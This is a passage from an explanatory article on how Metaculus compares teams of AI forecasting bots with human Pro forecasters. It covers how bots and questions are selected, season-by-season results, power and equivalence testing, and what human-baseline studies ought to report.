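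If the Pros had also said 62%, mf-bot-3 would have lost about 413 points on the question. It led the Pros by an average of about 7 points per question on at most 47 questions, or at most about 329 points in total, so at full weight this one miss would have put it behind them. Metaculus attributes the difference between the two rankings mainly to noise.

### Choosing the bots on other questions

The Pros qualified through their past forecasting records, but more than a hundred bots may enter a season, and most have no such record. Metaculus has to pick the best bots, and picking them by their scores on the shared questions would make them look better than they are.

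Suppose 100 bots are all exactly as good as the Pros. Over 100 shared questions, luck gives each bot's average head-to-head score a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what the spring results imply for individual bots. If the luck is independent, the ten highest scorers will average about +7 and the best one about +10. An organiser who chose those ten and reported the same scores would announce a clear win for AI, even though the same bots would average about zero on new questions.

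Real bots share some of their luck because many use the same models and news services, so the inflation would probably be smaller than 7 points. But in spring 2026 the Pros led by only 1.25 points, so even a little inflation could have changed who was ahead.

Metaculus therefore ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros do not answer, and the top ten form the team. Metaculus compares this to a qualification tournament. In spring 2026, this method kept two bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, off the team. Both finished in the top ten over all the scored questions and did well on the ones the Pros answered, but laertes and nostreambot had done better on the bot-only questions.

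Some luck can still carry over because both sets of questions cover the same months. A bot that happened to expect share prices to fall could gain on both a bot-only question about one stock index and a Pro question about another. Ranking the bots on an earlier season would reduce this carryover, but it would leave out new entrants and miss recent improvements.

### How Metaculus picks the Pros' questions

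In the first season, the Pros' questions came from the Quarterly Cup, a Metaculus tournament for people. The bots also answered other questions, including some that Metaculus wrote for them. The shared questions were therefore not a random sample of the bots' questions, and the first result applies most directly to questions like those in the Cup.

By the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus was drawing the Pros' questions at random from each week's bot questions, with some constraints to space out the Pros' work. The human answers are therefore missing completely at random, so the selection of questions doesn't bias a plain average over the shared set.

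A random draw can still produce an unusual mix. In spring 2026, 64% of the Pros' scored questions were yes-or-no, 27% numeric and 9% multiple-choice, compared with 56%, 31% and 13% of the bots' full set. The bots did relatively better on numeric questions and worse on the other two types. Reweighting the bot team's average to the full set's mix changes it only slightly, from −1.25 to about −1.1, because the effects of the different question types nearly cancel out.

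Metaculus later annulled 30 of the 327 questions, but only one of those was among the 100 that the Pros had answered. If annulment were unrelated to which questions were drawn for the Pros, about nine of the 30 would have been Pro questions, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Metaculus may check the Pros' questions more carefully, or it may have replaced faulty ones. Either way, the Pros' 99 scored questions are not quite a random third of the 297 that remained.

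### Missed questions

A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. When a member misses a question, Metaculus takes the median of the remaining members' forecasts, so the team has a forecast on every question even if individual members don't.

The bots missed far more questions than the Pros did. In spring 2026, the ten Pros together missed six of their 990 possible forecasts, while Preseen-Chestnut, a member of the bot team, missed 28 of the 99 shared questions.

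Suppose ten bots give an event chances of 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 90%, and the Pros say 60%. The bots' median is also 60%, so the bot team scores zero whether or not the event happens. If the bot at 90% doesn't answer, the median drops to 58%, and the team loses 3.4 points if the event happens and gains 4.9 if it doesn't. Such changes average out if bots fail to answer at random, for example because a service was down, but may not if bots tend to leave out the questions they would have got badly wrong.

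Metaculus's system rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability on the range of answers the question allows, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts. The rule is even-handed, since the website doesn't let people submit such forecasts either, but it still removes mistakes that a user of the bot would have seen.

### The results so far

Wilson reports the latest result, for summer 2026. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would typically have given to what happened if the Pros typically gave it 70%.

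| Season | Bots in the team | Average head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
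| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | – | 69.8% |

The Pros have been ahead in all six seasons, and their lead was statistically significant in three of them. The first comparison covered 113 weighted questions, the second-quarter 2025 comparison covered 93, and the spring 2026 comparison covered 99.

The weights deal with questions whose outcomes depend on one another. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. If the strain spread widely, most of the answers would be yes, so the 15 questions carried less information than 15 unrelated ones. For the bot contest, Metaculus gave each question in a logically related group of N a weight of:

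**log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)**

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as one and a half questions. Without weights, they would count as three independent pieces of evidence, and a test's results would look more precise than they are. By spring 2026, all the Pros' questions had a weight of 1.

The team sizes and question types changed over the six seasons. In 2024, Metaculus tried several team sizes on the bot-only questions and kept the best, which in the fourth quarter was a single bot. From 2025 it always used ten. It also added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the bots did badly on them at first. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025, so the new question types account for part of the decline since 2024.

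The bots gained 18.8 points between that season and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the change and too large to be chance. The two seasons used different questions, but the bots also improved on yes-or-no questions alone, from −14.8 to −2.5.

The spring result also shows why it helps to choose a scoring method in advance. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and their lead would have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.009) if Metaculus had counted wins. But counting wins rewards overconfidence. Suppose each event on a list has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 90% will beat one who always says 80% on four questions out of five, but will score 4.4 points worse per question on average, because the loss on the fifth question is larger than the gains on the other four combined.

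### Why a non-significant gap does not prove equality

Metaculus found no statistically significant difference between AI and human performance in either season of 2026. That does not show that the two are equal, and neither does the claim of parity on ForecastBench.

In the fourth quarter of 2024, for example, the Pros led by 8.9 points, but the lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). In the title of its write-up, Metaculus said that bots were closing the gap. A reader asked whether null results supported that claim, and the person who replied in Metaculus's comments conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic". In the next two seasons, the Pros won by about twice as much.

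The published p-values are also easy to misread because Wilson gives a one-sided value for spring (0.247) and a two-sided value for summer (0.935). A two-sided test would have given about 0.49 for spring, so comparing the published values exaggerates any step towards equality.

The summer gap is smaller than the spring gap, but the estimate is less precise. A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The 95% interval for summer therefore runs from about −6.6 to +6.1, so the bots could have been well behind the Pros or well ahead. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to +2.1.

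To show that two sides are about equal, an organiser has to state beforehand the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would count as evidence of rough equality because its interval stays between −5 and +5, but the summer result would not. With a margin of 3 points, neither would. A gap of 5 points is the difference between assigning a probability of 70% and one of 66.6% to the outcome that occurs, and whether that matters depends on what the forecasts are for.

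### How many shared questions a contest needs

The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average gap. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation across questions of about 18 points, which is much larger than the average gap of 1.25.

Power is the chance that a test will find a statistically significant difference when a gap of a given size really exists. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of shared questions must be about:

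**n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / true gap)²**

If the Pros really were 1.25 points better, detecting the gap would take (2.80 × 18.15 / 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions. A contest the size of the spring one, with 99 questions, would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it.

| True gap | Questions needed if the standard deviation is 18 | If it is 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | 80 |
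| 5 points | 100 | 320 |
| 2.5 points | 410 | 1,290 |
| 1.25 points | 1,650 | 5,140 |

The last column is there because the standard deviation varies a lot between seasons. It was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025. The standard error for summer 2026 implies about 32 if that contest also had around 100 shared questions. Planning from one season with a low standard deviation could therefore leave a contest with far too few shared questions.

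According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the main tournament repeats every four months. At 99 shared questions a season, reaching 1,650 would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then. Planning for the smallest gap that matters in practice would be more realistic. A hundred questions are enough to detect a gap of 5 points when results vary as little as they did in spring.

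### What the design leaves open

The random draw supports a conclusion about all the questions Metaculus gave the bots that season, but not about other kinds of questions.

All the questions have short deadlines; those in the spring contest resolved between January and May 2026. Metaculus acknowledges that it has not shown whether the best forecasters on one-year questions should also be trusted on 100-year ones.

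Questions that run longer would make contests slower and create another selection problem. Metaculus illustrates it with a ten-year tournament of 100 questions, each asking whether an event will happen before 2034. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years. After a year, about two questions will have resolved, both as yes. A forecaster who said 50% to everything will then lead one who correctly said 20% by 92 points per resolved question. By the end, with 20 yeses and 80 noes, the first forecaster will be behind by an average of 19 points per question. To prevent this, Metaculus's 2024 analysis excluded any question that resolved early until its scheduled resolution date.

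The main result also compares teams, but many users consult a single AI system. In spring, the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the forecasts worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

People looked better in the individual rankings than in the team result. Nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings use total scores, so they partly reflect how many questions each bot answered. They are still a reason not to describe parity between the teams as parity between a typical bot and a typical Pro.

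Metaculus also chooses the questions, hires the Pros, runs dozens of the bots and analyses the results. In 2024 it preferred questions whose probability was hard to look up elsewhere, so that a bot could not do well by copying. This makes the contest a better test of reasoning but leaves out many popular questions for which both people and bots can consult a market. If another organisation used the same method on its own questions, its results could show how much the outcome depends on Metaculus's choices. Alexander wants researchers to study how AI's success declines on less traditional questions.

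### What a study should report

Most studies disclose much less about their human baselines than Metaculus does. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline. One of those 49 states how much time people had, and one states their screen resolution.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when they reviewed 115 human baselines for *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They argue that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that AI is better than people, and they offer a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain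 why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

To judge selection bias, readers also need to know what happened to the items. The spring 2026 contest provides most of this information.

| What to report | Spring 2026 contest |
|---|---|
| Items offered to each side | 327 to the bots, 100 to the Pros |
| Items each participant answered | 96 to 99 of the 99 scored shared questions for each Pro, and 71 to 99 for the six team bots in the published top 20 |
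| Items in the overlap set | 99 |
| Reasons for the gaps | Random draw of the Pros' questions, annulled questions, service failures and badly formatted answers |
| Results outside the overlap set | Bots ranked on the other 198 scored questions, which the Pros did not answer |
| Dates of each side's information | Three days for the Pros, ending at the same time as the bots' 90 minutes |

Researchers should report how many questions they excluded for each reason. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported that it gave the Pros 100 questions, annulled four, and excluded three more because the versions in the two tournaments did not match. Readers can therefore account for all seven questions missing from the final 93.

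Results outside the shared set are the easiest to leave out because they don't enter the comparison, but they can show that the shared items are unusual. If an AI correctly diagnoses 90% of the shared cases but only 70% of the others, the shared cases were probably easier for it, and any lead it has over doctors there may not hold for the rest.
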